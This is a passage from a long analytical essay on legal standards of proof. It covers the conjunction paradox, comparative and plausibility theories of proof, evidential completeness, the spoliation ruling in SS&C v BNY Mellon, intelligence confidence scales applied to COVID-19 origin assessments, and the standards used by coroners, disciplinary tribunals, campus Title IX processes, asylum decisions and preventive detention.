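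Justice Richardson, who dissented, objected that a company might have to pay when it had very probably played no part in the injury. He also thought the majority was making the defendants pay because they were rich. The majority had a better reason, which was that all the defendants had allegedly sold the same dangerous drug without proper tests or warnings. In *Summers*, both hunters had fired, but in Mrs Brown's case only one of the two companies was at fault in the accident. Ross nevertheless suggests that companies with similar safety standards could share responsibility when nobody can identify the one that did the harm. British courts did something comparable for workers who had breathed asbestos while working for several negligent employers, relying on statistics about exposure and disease. Criminal courts have no such compromise, because giving every prisoner in the yard 99 per cent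 of a murder sentence would punish the innocent man almost as severely as the killers.

### Claims with several elements

Probabilism also runs into trouble with ordinary evidence when a claim has more than one element. A pedestrian who sues a driver must prove that the driver was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Suppose that the probability of each is 0.7 and that the two are independent. Each element passes the balance of probabilities, but the probability that both are true is

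**0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49**

The pedestrian has apparently proved everything the law requires, yet her claim is probably false. Cohen raised this problem in 1977, and scholars call it the conjunction paradox. Courts generally seem to assume that proving each element proves the whole claim.

Both approaches have a drawback. If a court requires only that each element be probable, it may order people to pay on claims that are very unlikely to be true as a whole. With five independent elements at 0.7, the probability that all of them are true is only 0.17. If the court requires the whole claim to be probable, claims with more elements become harder to prove. With two equally strong elements, each would need a probability of about 0.71, and with five, about 0.87. The strength of the evidence a claimant needs would then depend on how many elements the law happens to divide a wrong into. In the case that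 Lord Leggatt discusses, the calculation about the baby's oxygen supply followed the second approach.

The elements of real claims are often connected, which makes the problem smaller. Driving at twice the speed limit, for example, makes it more probable both that the driver was careless and that his carelessness caused the injury. Suppose the probability of causation rises to 0.9 if he was careless. The whole claim then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. Schwartz and Sober, in *The Conjunction Problem*, call the paradox a theoretical problem "of little if any consequence". *Death of Paradox* also doubts that it has much practical effect, because jurors may judge a claimant's story as a whole even though the judge lists the elements one by one.

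But jurors who consider the whole story may still misjudge its probability. In experiments by Irvine, most people averaged the strength of the evidence for the different elements, and fewer than 10 per cent multiplied. Averaging 0.7 and 0.7 gives 0.7, so a juror who averages will not notice that the whole claim is less probable than either part. Averaging can also hide an unproven element. If carelessness has a probability of 0.9 and causation only 0.3, the average is 0.6, although the claimant has failed to prove causation and should lose.

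### Comparing the two sides' stories

The law professor Edward Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that the mistake is to compare the claim with a fixed threshold of 0.5. In his view, a civil court should compare the probability of the claimant's story with the probability of the defendant's. The pedestrian's case leaves four possibilities:

| Possibility | Probability |
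|---|---|
| The driver was careless and caused the injury | 0.49 |
| The driver was careless but did not cause the injury | 0.21 |
| The driver was not careless but caused the injury | 0.21 |
| The driver was not careless and did not cause the injury | 0.09 |

The pedestrian's story is more than twice as probable as any of the other three, so she wins. The philosopher Rafal Urbaniak objects that Cheng gets this result by splitting the defence into separate stories. The driver is not liable if any of those stories is true, and their combined probability is 0.51. If the pedestrian's claim has to be more probable than its denial, she loses.

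Urbaniak's objection is convincing, because the law does not require a defendant to choose one way of being innocent. Schachtman Law's *Reinventing the Burden of Proof* similarly argues that a defendant need not offer any story and may win by discrediting the claimant's evidence. Splitting the defence into more alternatives makes the difficulty worse. If the claimant's explanation of an illness has a probability of 0.4 and there are ten other possible causes at 0.06 each, her explanation is far more probable than any one of them, but it is still probably wrong. The House of Lords rejected this sort of reasoning in the case of the *Popi M*, the ship that had supposedly hit a submarine.

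Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo also think courts compare stories, but they don't think the comparison is fundamentally about probability. In their theory, called relative plausibility, judges and jurors ask which side better explains the evidence. A good explanation is coherent and simple, covers most of the evidence, and fits what people already know. In a civil case the more plausible explanation wins, while a criminal conviction requires the prosecution's explanation to be much better than the defence's. Psychologists have similarly found that jurors build a story from the evidence rather than assign a number to each element.

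Describing the process this way doesn't by itself solve the conjunction problem. Adding a motive and a plan can make a story of murder easier to believe, but a story with more details can never be more probable than the same story with fewer. Allen and Pardo's theory also has to account for the *Popi M*, where the better of two explanations was still a bad one.

Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, argues that the two theories answer different questions and so are not rivals. He uses the vision researcher David Marr's distinction between what a system does and how it does it. For example, a program's task may be to sort numbers from low to high, and its method may be to repeatedly swap neighbouring numbers. Showing that this method is slow would not show that the program does something other than sort. Lazic thinks Allen and Pardo describe the task of a court, which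 is to compare explanations, while probability theory supplies a method for doing it consistently.

Lazic relies on a result by the physicist Richard Cox. Cox showed that if degrees of plausibility are numbers that obey some basic rules, they can be rescaled to follow the laws of probability. One such rule is that the order in which evidence is considered should not change the conclusion. The relative plausibility of two explanations is then the odds between them after the evidence. Lazic also shows how the method could allow for the qualities that Allen and Pardo value. For instance, a court could reduce the odds on a story that requires six strangers to have committed a murder together. He concedes that the size of the reduction is a matter of judgment.

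Lazic is persuasive that jurors' failure to calculate does not refute probabilism as an account of how they ought to reason. His treatment of the conjunction problem is less successful. He first says that there is no need to work out the joint probability, because the law asks only whether each element meets the standard. That accepts the rule under which someone may have to pay on a claim with a probability of 0.17. He then multiplies the odds on the two elements:

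**0.7/0.3 × 0.7/0.3 ≈ 5.4**

This comparison favours the pedestrian by more than five to one because it uses only the first and last rows of the table, 0.49 and 0.09. It leaves out the 0.42 probability that exactly one element is true, in which case the driver should also win. Lazic's use of Cox makes the problem harder for Allen and Pardo too. If consistent judgments of plausibility must follow the laws of probability, two independent elements that each have a plausibility of 0.7 have a joint plausibility of 0.49, and a court that speaks only of explanations must still decide whether that is enough.

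## Whether the evidence is complete enough to decide

A probability gives the balance of the evidence but does not measure how much evidence there is. Suppose $5,000 is missing from a charity's account and the trustees suspect the treasurer. In one case, an accountant has read the bank records, checked who had the passwords and interviewed everyone with access. The evidence points both ways, and she puts the probability that he took the money at 60 per cent. In the other case, nobody has investigated. A trustee has heard a rumour that the treasurer took it, from someone whose gossip is true about six times in ten, so the probability is again 60 per cent.

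Both allegations meet the balance of probabilities standard, but few people would want the trustees to act on the rumour. The bank records could easily raise the rumour's probability to 95 per cent or cut it to 5, whereas the accountant has already read them and little remains that could change her mind.

### Keynes and Nance on weight

The economist John Maynard Keynes described this difference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). New evidence can make a claim more or less probable, but in his view it always adds to the "weight" of the evidence, meaning how much relevant evidence there is. Lawyers usually use "weight" to mean how persuasive one side's evidence is compared with the other's. Persuasiveness in this sense depends on the ratio of evidence for a claim to evidence against it, while Keynes's weight depends on the total. If the evidence on both sides doubles, the ratio stays the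 same and Keynes's weight doubles.

The picture is rough, because nobody has a unit for measuring evidence. It also doesn't account for known gaps in the evidence. If the trustees find out that a camera overlooks the charity's office, they know more than before, but they also know that they lack something important. For a decision, it is more useful to treat evidential weight as completeness, or how much of the relevant and obtainable evidence the decision-maker has seen.

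Some legal scholars want jurors to check that the evidence is both persuasive enough and complete enough. The law professor Dale Nance argued in 2016 that the judge should check completeness, because jurors cannot order documents or call witnesses and rarely know what other evidence exists. A judge can make the parties hand over documents, stop a case that has too little evidence to put to a jury, and penalise a party who hides evidence. The jury should then decide on the balance of what it has heard. How complete the evidence must be depends on how much further evidence would cost and how much it would help, so a dispute over a fence needs less investigation than a murder.

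Nance's division of labour prevents a claimant from losing because of a gap that nobody could have filled. Its weakness is that judges in common-law countries also depend on the parties to tell them what evidence exists. If a witness might embarrass both sides, neither will mention her, and the judge may never know that the evidence is incomplete.

### What more evidence is worth

Decision theory offers a way to tell when an investigation has gone far enough. Suppose that dismissing an honest treasurer and keeping a dishonest one each carry a loss of 10. If there is a 60 per cent probability that the treasurer is dishonest, dismissing him has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10, or 4, and keeping him has an expected loss of 0.6 × 10, or 6. Trustees who have to act now should therefore dismiss him.

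Now suppose they have only the rumour and can pay for an audit that is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not he took the money.

| Audit result | He took it | He did not | Better decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against him | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | Dismiss | 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 |
| In his favour | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | Keep | 0.06 × 10 = 0.6 |

The expected loss falls to 0.4 + 0.6, or 1. The audit saves 3, so it is worth buying for any price below 3. Delay counts as part of the price. If the audit costs 1 and each week of waiting costs 0.5, because a thief could take more or an honest man stays under suspicion, the trustees should order it only if

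**1 + 0.5 × number of weeks < 3**

which means that it must take less than four weeks.

As with Pauker and Kassirer's medical tests, more evidence has value only if it could change what someone does. An audit that was right only 60 per cent of the time would be worth nothing, because a result in the treasurer's favour would lower the probability only to 50 per cent, and the trustees would still have no reason to prefer keeping him. Even the better audit would be worthless if they started at 97 per cent, because a favourable result would leave the probability at 78 per cent.

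The calculation accounts for the different reactions to the two allegations without a second threshold for weight. After the rumour, the trustees have a third option, which is to wait and investigate. After the accountant's work, waiting would gain them nothing, so only the other two options remain.

### Evidence that a party destroys

Unlike the trustees, who want to know the truth, the people who hold the evidence in a lawsuit usually want to win. Courts therefore need rules that discourage them from hiding evidence. A party must meet its own burden of production, and each side can usually require the other to hand over relevant documents, including those that hurt the other side's case. If a party withholds something, the court may draw an adverse inference, meaning it assumes the missing evidence would have hurt that party.

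In the English case of *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones. The shop would not give them back. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should assume it was of the finest quality and set the damages to match.

An adverse inference can be ordinary reasoning about probability. If 30 per cent of companies with damaging records would destroy them, compared with 3 per cent of companies with harmless ones, the destruction has a likelihood ratio of 10. But courts also use the inference to stop people from benefiting by destroying evidence, and that aim may justify assuming something worse than the evidence supports.

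The Supreme Court of Canada's *SS&C Technologies Canada Corp. v. Bank of New York Mellon Corp.* (2026) concerns how far the inference should go. SS&C sold pricing data that financial institutions use to value securities. Its contract barred the bank, BNY, from sharing the data even with related companies. In October 2016 a technical glitch revealed that one related company, CIBC Mellon, had been getting the data free. That December, according to Blaney McMurtry's *Spoliation* (2026), SS&C asked BNY to keep its records of who had received the data, how much each had received and what BNY had earned from sharing it. BNY refused because it thought it had not broken the contract.

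At the trial on damages, BNY could account for only 44.6 per cent of the data. The judge inferred that unauthorised companies in its group had used the rest, and charged BNY for that share at what he took to be the contract rate. He awarded SS&C about US$5.7 million. SS&C had claimed almost US$890 million, including a late fee that compounded at 1.5 per cent a month.

The Supreme Court unanimously held that BNY had committed spoliation, the intentional destruction or concealment of evidence to affect a lawsuit. A party alleging it must prove four things on the balance of probabilities:

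- the other side intentionally destroyed, altered or concealed the evidence
- a lawsuit was under way or reasonably expected at the time
- the evidence was relevant to it
- it is reasonable to infer that the aim was to affect the lawsuit

Torys' *Spoiler alert* (2026) notes that a court should have little difficulty inferring the fourth from the first three. The court must then presume that the destroyed evidence was unfavourable to the party that destroyed it. If that party cannot show otherwise, the judge must draw an inference strong enough to fill the gap left by the missing evidence, but has discretion over the inference's content and extent.

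The trial judge had inferred that other companies in the group made more than trivial use of the data. The Supreme Court thought the surviving evidence already showed this, so BNY had lost nothing by refusing to keep its records. As many as 65 companies may have received the data over seventeen years, but Bennett Jones' *The Supreme Court of Canada Affirms Mandatory Adverse Inference for Spoliation* (2026) points out that the award assumed BNY had shared each missing item only once. If ten companies had used the same item, the unpaid fees could have been about ten times as high. The Court called the damages "untethered from the facts of the case" (quoted in Mach, *SCC rules Bank of New York Mellon's destruction of evidence*, 2026) and sent the case back for findings on how many companies used the data and how often.

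SS&C wanted a rule closer to *Armory*, under which a party that destroys evidence pays the most that the other side could claim, but the Supreme Court refused. Such a rule would deter destruction, but the payment might have little to do with the loss, and SS&C's claim was 156 times the original award. The flexible rule is hard to apply, because the trial judge must now make specific findings about numbers that only the missing records could have shown.

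The Court left open whether a party can commit spoliation through negligence. American federal courts may presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it. Careless destruction leaves the same gap in the evidence as deliberate destruction, although a focus on intent makes sense for punishing misconduct. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police failed to refrigerate the clothing of a boy who had been sexually assaulted, which limited what the laboratory could learn from it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Larry Youngblood, whom a jury had convicted of the assault, because the police had not acted in bad faith. A newer DNA test cleared him in 2000.

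### Reporting probability and confidence separately

A verdict gives only the result, but advisory bodies can also report how good their evidence is. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American standard for intelligence analysis, analysts should state how likely something is and, separately, how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. Low confidence usually means the information is scant, fragmentary or possibly unreliable.

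The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, also has two scales. It rates confidence from very low to very high, according to how strong and consistent the evidence is, and uses a separate set of words for probability. The table shows the percentages for some of these words and for the closest American terms.

| Term | Directive 203 | IPCC |
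|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95 | 90–100 |
| Likely | 55–80 | 66–100 |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55 | 33–66 |
| Unlikely | 20–45 | 0–33 |
| Very unlikely | 5–20 | 0–10 |

At 60 per cent, the allegation against the treasurer would be "likely" in an American intelligence report and "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report.

Readers often miss the intended meaning even within one system. In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports. People read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends, taking "very likely" to mean something less probable and "very unlikely" to mean something more probable. They did better when the sentence itself also gave the probability in numbers. In an earlier experiment, letting readers consult a table of definitions helped much less.

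Using two scales can also confuse readers. Someone who reads that an agency has "low confidence" that an event is likely may conclude that the agency thinks it unlikely. Directive 203 therefore prohibits analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

### Where COVID-19 came from

Public accounts of American assessments of the origin of COVID-19 have often left out this distinction. The two main hypotheses are that an infected animal passed the virus to people, perhaps at a market in Wuhan, and that the virus escaped in a research-related accident, most likely at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2021, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Lab leak debate*, several agencies favoured a natural origin with low confidence and one favoured a laboratory with moderate confidence. Scientific American's *Lab-Leak Intelligence Reports Aren’t Scientific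 Conclusions* identifies the agency that favoured a laboratory as the FBI, and reports that the Department of Energy later favoured a laboratory too, with low confidence.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published their positions on the origin of COVID-19 in June 2023. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favored a natural origin. The FBI and the Department of Energy, for different reasons, favored a laboratory origin. The CIA and another agency were undecided. All of them considered both hypotheses plausible, and they disagreed largely because they gave different weight to intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps in each (ODNI, 2023).

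In January 2025 the CIA shifted to the view that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but with low confidence, which, according to Fortune (2025), means that the evidence is deficient, inconclusive or contradictory. Officials told CBS News that the agency had reached this view from the same data as before. A memo from that month, which the nonprofit newsroom U.S. Right to Know obtained through a lawsuit, shows three agencies favouring a laboratory origin, while four agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured a natural one. Two unnamed agencies had changed their confidence levels because of new reporting, according to the newsroom's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*.

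Counting the agencies on each side is a poor way to estimate the probability of either origin. The agencies share much of their evidence, so another agency on one side doesn't count as another independent witness. The CIA's change could also have been small, because an analyst who moves from 50 to 55 per cent goes from undecided to "likely", and the public accounts give no figure for the change.

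The confidence levels disappeared in June 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard released a large set of documents in her last days as Director of National Intelligence. The accompanying statement, ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, treats the virus's "lab-leak origins" as a fact and accuses Anthony Fauci, a former head of the government's infectious disease institute, of hiding his part in them. In *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*, DiResta (2026) found no intelligence assessment in the documents that supports the headline. One of the documents, a May 2020 report from the Livermore national laboratory, found that the Wuhan institute had the capabilities needed for a leak but, as U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* acknowledges, did not conclude that a leak had occurred.

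Gabbard's claim also has two parts, that the virus came from a laboratory and that research with American funding produced it, so the claim must be less probable than a laboratory origin alone.

Virologists who study the question are less divided than the agencies, and most favour an animal origin. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes studies in which the earliest known cases cluster around the market. Michael Worobey, who worked on them, put the chance of such a coincidence at 1 in 10,000 if the virus came from a laboratory. Treating that figure as the probability of a laboratory origin would be the prosecutor's fallacy. The figure also depends on the known cases being a fair sample. If doctors looked harder for cases near the market, the known cases would cluster there wherever the outbreak began. In *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable* (2026),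 the physicist Weissman disputes the market analysis and argues that the virus reached people earlier and elsewhere.

An advisory group to the World Health Organization spent three years studying the origin of COVID-19 and reported in June 2025. It found an animal origin the best supported hypothesis, but said the question would remain unsettled until more data arrived. China had not supplied much of the information the group needed to assess a laboratory leak. The evidence for an animal origin is also incomplete, because nobody has found an infected animal from the Wuhan market.

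Some of the missing evidence could matter a great deal. Several researchers at the Wuhan institute fell ill in autumn 2019. ODNI thinks this supports neither hypothesis because their symptoms fit many diseases, which amounts to a likelihood ratio of about 1. ODNI also believes the institute keeps blood samples and health records for its laboratory staff. Institute officials have said staff samples all tested negative for antibodies to the virus. If outsiders could test samples from that autumn, a positive result would greatly strengthen the case for a laboratory accident.

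China's secrecy is weak evidence of a leak, although a judge might hold it against China under the spoliation rule. Chinese officials had reasons to hide embarrassing facts about both the market and the laboratory, and notes in Gabbard's release record Fauci's worry that the rapid cleaning of the market had destroyed evidence there. If officials would have been about equally secretive whether the virus came from the market or the laboratory, their secrecy hardly changes the odds. The American government is also withholding material. Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, reports that a retired officer who helped review the intelligence disputes ODNI's claim that it cannot release more.

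Governments can set policy on future pandemics before they know how this one began. The virologist Jesse Bloom recommends reducing the risks from both research and animals while the investigation continues. Suppose that stricter laboratory rules would save ten times what they cost if a laboratory accident caused this pandemic and could cause another. The rules would be worthwhile if the probability of that were above 10 per cent, so people who put a laboratory origin at 30 per cent or at 70 per cent should all support them.

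### When the evidence runs out

An intelligence agency can say that it does not know, but a court rules against the party with the burden of proof if the evidence does not meet the standard. That ruling does not show that the allegation is false. In Pool A, for example, 115 of the 200 people the jury acquitted were guilty.

A failure to find proof counts against a claim only if the search would probably have found proof had the claim been true. If the trustees' audit clears the treasurer, the probability that he took the money falls from 60 to 14 per cent. If they never order the audit, the lack of proof against him leaves the probability at 60 per cent, although they may still have to treat him as innocent.

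Scotland's two acquittal verdicts, "not guilty" and "not proven", had the same legal effect, and appeal courts discouraged trial judges from explaining the difference. Supporters of "not proven" saw it as a safeguard for the accused and an honest answer when jurors had suspicions but too little evidence. Critics said it left the acquitted person stigmatized and the alleged victim without a clear result.

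The 2019 study for the Scottish Government bears on Laudan's reading of the "not proven" verdict. In it, 64 mock juries watched a filmed trial for rape or assault. Some could choose between "guilty", "not guilty" and "not proven", and others only between the first two. Jurors were less likely to favour conviction when "not proven" was available. They understood it inconsistently, and some mistakenly believed that it allowed a retrial. The verdict therefore seems to have affected who was convicted, while giving the public little reliable information about what the jury thought.

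The Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025 abolished the "not proven" verdict. If some jurors who would have chosen it now vote to convict, the change will produce more convictions, both correct and mistaken. The same Act also makes conviction harder by raising the majority needed for a guilty verdict from eight of the fifteen jurors to ten.

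## How tribunals and agencies choose a standard

Coroners, professional regulators, universities and immigration officials also have to decide disputed facts. Their mistakes affect different people than mistakes at trial do, so neither the civil nor the criminal standard obviously suits them. Several of these bodies have changed their standard since 2011.

### Suicide findings at inquests

An inquest is a coroner's inquiry into how someone died. It has no defendant and cannot send anyone to prison, but coroners and inquest juries in England and Wales used to need proof beyond reasonable doubt before recording a suicide. The rule originated when suicide was a crime.

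The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Maughan) v HM Senior Coroner for Oxfordshire* (2020) ended the rule that an inquest jury had to be sure a death was suicide before formally concluding that it was. James Maughan died in his prison cell in July 2016. The coroner thought the jury could not safely be sure that he had meant to die, and so ruled out a formal conclusion of suicide. But the coroner let the jury describe the death in its own words on the balance of probabilities, and it found that Maughan had probably intended to kill himself. His brother objected that the jury's description made a finding the law barred it from making as a formal conclusion. The courts agreed that two standards in one inquest made no sense, but they kept the lower one. The High Court ruled this way on 26 July 2018, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision by three votes to two.

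A mistaken finding of suicide mostly hurts the family. Relatives may feel stigma, some regard suicide as a mortal sin, and they can lose life insurance or an employer's death benefit. If an inquest misses a suicide, prisons and health services don't learn what went wrong, and strangers may suffer as a result. Lady Arden, who gave the leading judgment, relied partly on this need for accurate records. She also reasoned that civil proceedings normally use the civil standard, with rare exceptions such as contempt of court, where someone's liberty is at risk. The family's lawyer argued that relatives have few means of defending themselves at an inquest, because they cannot make closing arguments on the facts and get little public money for lawyers.

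The majority applied the same standard to findings of unlawful killing, which can harm a living suspect. An inquest is not allowed to name the killer, but people who know the facts may guess who it is. Lady Arden answered that a jury's narrative could already point to someone, and that a coroner can adjourn if a prosecution seems likely. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, Lord Kerr, who dissented, saw nothing wrong with treating these two findings as a special category. He also thought that the coroners' rules had written the criminal standard into law, so only Parliament could change it.

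The Office for National Statistics has looked for an effect on the suicide figures. Its official count combines deaths that coroners attribute to intentional self-harm with deaths from injury or poisoning where they could not determine the intent. The table shows the sum of the two rates, in deaths per 100,000 people in England and Wales (ONS, 2025).

| Year of registration | Intentional self-harm | Undetermined intent | Total |
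|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| 2017 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 9.5 |
| 2024 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 11.4 |

After the change, coroners seem to have recorded as suicides some deaths they would once have left undetermined. This shift does not affect the official total, which already included both groups. It also cannot explain most of the rise in the first column, since the undetermined rate fell by only 0.5 after 2017 while the self-harm rate rose by 2.4. If the new standard had also moved many deaths out of the accidental categories, those categories should have shrunk, but accidental poisonings rose by 47 per cent, probably because of drug deaths.

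The ONS concludes that the change probably increased recorded suicides, but not enough to break the long-run series. The suicide rate also rose in 2018 and 2019 in Scotland, which did not change its standard. The start date is also unclear, because some coroners had advice to anticipate the change in late 2017. Swinand (2024), in *The Potential Impact of Changes in Burden of Proof to Determine Suicide*, compared England and Wales with Ireland, which kept the criminal standard, and estimated that the change added 8 to 20 per cent to deaths attributed to suicide. That estimate depends on the assumption that the two places would otherwise have followed the same trend.

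Adopting a lower standard of proof does not ensure that decision-makers apply it consistently. Australian coroners already use the balance of probabilities, but *Briginshaw* has influenced how they apply it to suicide. *Coronial Practice, Indigeneity and Suicide* reports that coroners differ considerably about what *Briginshaw* requires, and that one found it harder to apply than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

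### Lawyers accused of misconduct

A disciplinary tribunal may end a lawyer's career by wrongly finding misconduct, or put future clients at risk by wrongly clearing someone. British regulators of most other professions had moved to the civil standard by the late 2010s, many after the inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered his patients. The Law Society of Scotland's *Discipline tribunal south of border to adopt civil standard of proof* reports that the barristers' regulator in England and Wales adopted it for misconduct from 1 April 2019. The solicitors' tribunal there adopted it for cases begun from 25 November that year.

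Scotland took longer to change. In the Scottish Solicitors' Discipline Tribunal's *Standard of Proof Consultation* (2019), fifteen of nineteen responses favoured keeping the criminal standard, and the tribunal kept it. Respondents' views largely followed their interests. Solicitors and the bodies that represent them wanted to keep the criminal standard, while the Law Society of Scotland sent two responses, with its Council favouring the criminal standard and its Regulatory Committee the civil one.

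Defenders of the criminal standard argued that the public was safe because the tribunal already convicted most of the solicitors who came before it. The tribunal recognised that this argument was weak, since it had no figures for the cases that the regulator never brought because the evidence fell short of the criminal standard. If a regulator prosecutes only its strongest 20 complaints and wins 19, its success rate is 95 per cent however many guilty solicitors it does not prosecute.

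According to the Scottish Solicitors' Discipline Tribunal's *Consultation on Standard of Proof* (2024), the Lord President, Scotland's most senior judge, later refused to approve a rule that would have written the criminal standard into the tribunal's procedure. In December 2025 the tribunal voted for the civil standard. A solicitors' group complained in Scottish Legal News' *Why has the standard of proof in solicitor disciplinary cases been reduced?* that the tribunal's four-sentence announcement, *Standard of Proof* (2025), gave no reasons. In 2019 the tribunal had planned to learn from the English tribunal's experience, but the announcement does not mention it.

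The standard of proof for disciplining advocates, Scotland's specialist courtroom lawyers, has been disputed. Between October 2023 and June 2024, the previous Lord President suggested that their professional body, the Faculty of Advocates, consider the civil standard, which is the balance of probabilities. The Faculty opened a public consultation on 17 July 2026 (Judiciary of Scotland, *Lord President encourages responses to Faculty consultation on its Disciplinary Rules*, 2026). The draft rules adopt the civil standard and raise the fines and compensation that an advocate may have to pay (Faculty of Advocates, 2026). The Faculty plans to submit a final version for the Lord President's approval.

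The Scottish Law Agents' Society, which had complained about the solicitors' tribunal, objected ten days before the consultation closed on 18 September. In Scottish Legal News' *SLAS condemns Faculty attempt to reduce standard of proof in disciplinary cases*, the society's secretary called the tribunal a "quasi-criminal forum", where a prosecutor brings the case and the penalty can be a fine. He also relied on a 2005 ruling that the criminal standard applies to all disciplinary proceedings against lawyers. The ruling came from the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries.

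The society's better argument is that the high standard has made up for protections the accused would have at a trial. The solicitors' tribunal accepts hearsay and, unlike a Scottish criminal court, does not require corroboration. But a tribunal that strikes off a lawyer is partly deciding who may practise in future. Kaplow thought a threshold based on the probability of harm worked well for similar licensing decisions, and a regulator that believes a solicitor probably stole from clients has good reason not to license that person. This reasoning does not extend to fines, which protect future clients mainly by deterrence. A tribunal could sensibly require more proof for a fine than for a restriction on practice, even though the fine may be the lighter penalty.

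### Sexual misconduct on American campuses

Title IX, a 1972 law, forbids sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money. It requires colleges to respond to allegations that one student sexually assaulted another, and the federal government has repeatedly changed the standard of proof they must use.

| Year | Federal position |
|---|---|
| 2011 | A letter from the Department of Education tells schools to use preponderance of the evidence |
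| 2017 | The department withdraws the letter and also allows clear and convincing evidence |
| 2020 | Regulations keep the choice, but a school must use the same standard for students and staff, and colleges must hold live hearings with cross-examination |
| 2024 | New regulations require a preponderance unless the school uses clear and convincing evidence in all comparable cases |
| 2025 | A federal court strikes down the 2024 regulations, and the department goes back to enforcing those of 2020 |

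Complainants and their supporters argue that the two students have an equal claim to an education. If a college wrongly clears an attacker, the victim may have to share a building with him or leave. A civil court would decide a lawsuit over the same assault on a preponderance of the evidence, so a stricter campus standard seems to treat a complainant's word as worth less than other people's.

Accused students reply that expulsion for sexual assault can keep them out of other universities and many careers. They also dispute the comparison with a civil court, where a defendant can obtain documents, compel witnesses to attend and have a lawyer question the accuser. Many colleges offered none of this in the years after 2011. In *Doe v. Brandeis University* (2016), a federal judge did not object to the preponderance standard itself, but he was troubled that Brandeis had kept a higher standard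 for most other misconduct while removing basic protections from students accused of sexual misconduct.

Under Kaplan's rule, a preponderance standard suits a college that considers a wrongful finding and a wrongful clearance equally bad. American trial judges, on average, equate clear and convincing evidence with a 73 per cent probability, which suits a college that considers a wrongful finding nearly three times as bad. But if the panel has heard only one side's witnesses, raising the threshold is a poor substitute for hearing the other side's.

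The effect of these changes on findings is hard to establish. Many colleges already used the preponderance standard before 2011, and the federal law that makes them publish campus crime reports does not require them to publish how many accused students they found responsible.

### Asylum claims

The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a "well-founded fear" of persecution. In 1987 the House of Lords held that this requires only a reasonable degree of likelihood of persecution, and the U.S. Supreme Court suggested that same year that a 10 per cent chance could be enough. The test is low because wrongly rejecting a claim may send a person to prison, torture or death, which is worse than admitting someone who did not need protection. Applicants also rarely have documents from the government they are fleeing. English courts therefore applied the lower test to past events as well as future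 ones.

The Nationality and Borders Act 2022 split the asylum decision in two for claims made from 28 June that year. An official must first decide, on the balance of probabilities, whether the applicant has a characteristic such as a religion or political opinion that could lead to persecution, and whether the applicant really fears it. The official then decides whether persecution is reasonably likely. The government wanted a more rigorous test of whether claims were genuine. The UN refugee agency objected that the Refugee Convention calls for a single assessment of the whole claim.

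Splitting the decision can protect the wrong person. Suppose that only real converts to a banned religion face persecution, and that two men each say they have secretly converted.

| | Probability that he converted | Probability of persecution if he did | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Second man | 60% | 30% | 18% |

The first man is in more danger, but his claim fails at the first step. The second man passes that step, so the official treats his conversion as a fact and considers a 30 per cent risk, which could well count as a reasonable likelihood. Under the old test, both men might have succeeded. The first man could still rely on the human rights rule against returning anyone to torture or inhuman treatment, which kept the lower standard of proof.

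Officials granted about three quarters of claims at the first decision in 2022 and just under half in 2024. The higher standard may have contributed to the fall, but the mix of nationalities also changed, and in 2023 the Home Office was clearing a backlog of older claims that were not subject to the new test.

### Detaining people for what they may do

Asylum decisions are partly predictions, and some criminal justice decisions are almost entirely predictions. A judge deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial, or to keep an offender locked up after the sentence ends, has to estimate what that person would do if released. In *Addington* the U.S. Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence to commit someone to a mental hospital, but it did not decide how probable the future harm must be.

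In *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, Jellema (2025) uses the four-outcome rule in a calculation for a hypothetical sanction of up to two years in a treatment centre for people with several convictions for violence.

| Outcome | First values | Revised values |
|---|---|---|
| Release someone harmless | 0 | 0 |
| Detain someone who would have been violent | −0.05 | −0.35 |
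| Detain someone harmless | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Release someone who is then violent | −1 | −1 |
| **Threshold for detention** | **10%** | **52%** |

The first values follow the psychologist John Monahan's suggestion that it might be better for ten harmless people to be committed than for one killer to go free. Jellema finds the resulting 10 per cent threshold far too low and reconsiders the values. Monahan was comparing a murder with three days in hospital, but the hypothetical sanction lasts up to two years, and many violent crimes are much less serious than murder. The revised values give a threshold of about one half, which Jellema accepts as reasonable.

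This is a good way to expose an assumption that nobody would defend once they saw where it led. But it doesn't derive the threshold from the costs, because Jellema chose the costs partly by considering what threshold seemed reasonable. Someone who found 30 per cent reasonable could just as easily choose costs that produced it.

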